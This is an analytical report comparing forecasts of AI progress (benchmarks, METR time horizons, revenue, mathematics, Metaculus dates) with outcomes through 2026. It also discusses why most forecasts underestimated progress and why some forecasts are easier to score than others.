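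Cotra's probabilities imply that AI will manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. When about 60% of the time had passed, it had managed four, including one rated "probably" and one rated "arguably". A steady pace would have produced about three by then, so progress was roughly a third faster. Cotra herself estimates that progress has been 30 to 50% faster than she predicted.

Some of the scores are debatable. AI systems had proved new theorems, but several people told Cotra that the systems could not explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. She also left much of the scoring to two AI models, which gave different answers about the birthday party. One answer was that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone documenting it, and the other was that this had not happened yet.

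### Expert panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked about METR's time horizon. Most respondents expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April, according to Todd, who is on the panel. He had forecast six hours, which still seems on track.

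Some panellists may have answered before METR published its result for Mythos Preview in May. The longest 80% horizon they knew of would then have been about that of Opus 4.6, a little over an hour. Growth from that level to three hours by December implies a doubling time of seven to eight months, so they were probably extending the older trend.

Todd's benchmark forecasts were more optimistic than most but still far too low. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath's research-level problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters underestimated progress even more than the experts did. The institute has concluded that its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks.

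Many of these errors came from a change in trend. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested different curves on results not used to fit them, and found strong evidence that three of four capability measures had accelerated because of reasoning models. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth would last, and Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one.

He also misjudged how percentage scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark slightly more than doubles a model's odds of success, as does going from 10% to 20%, though the first gain seems much less impressive. Going from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A forecaster who expects a low score to keep rising by the same number of percentage points will therefore predict too little progress.

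AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though checking the proof could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

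Some people expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Todd finds that AI company leaders were also somewhat too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

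### Doubling times and dates that moved

A fitted trend can go out of date within months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Within three months it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the original rate and 5.9-fold at the revised rate, so a one-year forecast based on the original estimate would have been too low by at least a factor of two.

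On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the predicted time until general AI had shortened from about 50 years to about five by 2025, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The forecast date for "weakly general AI" then moved later, to August 2028 as of July 2026, even though benchmark scores were rising fast.

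The question's conditions may explain much of this. A single system has to pass several specific tests, including a strict conversation test and the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If no company runs one of them, the predicted date can move later even while AI improves at other tasks. The question is still open, so nobody can score it yet.

### Direction and size of the errors

The table compares the main forecasts with the results so far. "Too early" means that the forecaster expected too much progress.

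| Forecast | Basis | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 (Hypermind) | Above the trend in model size | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | Fast scenario | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | Judgment | 88% | 81% | 7 points too high |
| 80% horizon of 4 hours (*AI 2027* graph) | Faster than the trend | End of 2025 | Spring 2026 | About 4 months too early |
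| Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Fast scenario | $38 billion | About $65 billion | About 40% too low |
| 80% horizon of 3 hours (expert panel) | Probably the old trend | End of 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 months too late |
| 50% horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | Old trend, raised slightly | 24 hours | About 40 hours by September | At least 40% too low |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | Between the old and new trends | 32% | 94% by September | At least 62 points too low |
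| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | Judgment | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July | At least 10% too low |
| Doubling time of cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | Fitted trend | 8 months | 4.7 months or less | At least 1.7 times too long |

Forecasters who stayed close to an older trend mostly expected too little progress, while those who assumed a large acceleration were often a few months early. Most of the forecasts for 2026 were too low because AI progress sped up after 2024 and stayed fast, so their errors are not independent. They are closer to one surprise than to several, and they don't establish that the next surprise will be in the same direction.

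### Which forecasts can be scored

Forecasts about tests are overrepresented because a published score immediately shows whether they were right. Most of these tests consist of tasks that a computer can grade, so forecasters mostly check their predictions against the kind of work where AI improves fastest. Cotra chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that this also made them easier for AI.

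AI's time horizon can vary greatly with the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt writes that he had expected the horizon on easily checked programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long. He thinks the horizon on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, and he sees no sign that this gap is growing quickly.

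Naam puts the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and believes it is widening. If experts disagree this much about what AI can do at work today, they would struggle to agree on whether a forecast about real work had come true.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadline also biases the results toward underestimates. A reviewer can tell that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low as soon as AI passes it, but usually can't tell that one was too high until the year ends. Suppose that of ten forecasts for December, five will turn out too low and five too high. If AI has passed three of the low ones by October, a reviewer that month will find three underestimates and no overestimates. Todd published his review in October. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but he could not yet count it as an error.

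A few forecasts about AI's wider effects can now be checked. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters also expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and he finds that they were right. These forecasts were of small changes over a year or two, so they are weak evidence of how well the same people can predict large ones.

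Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters lack enough resolved forecasts to calibrate their methods. The problem is worst for the largest claims. AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart, and nobody will be able to score either date this century unless full automation happens far sooner than those researchers expect.
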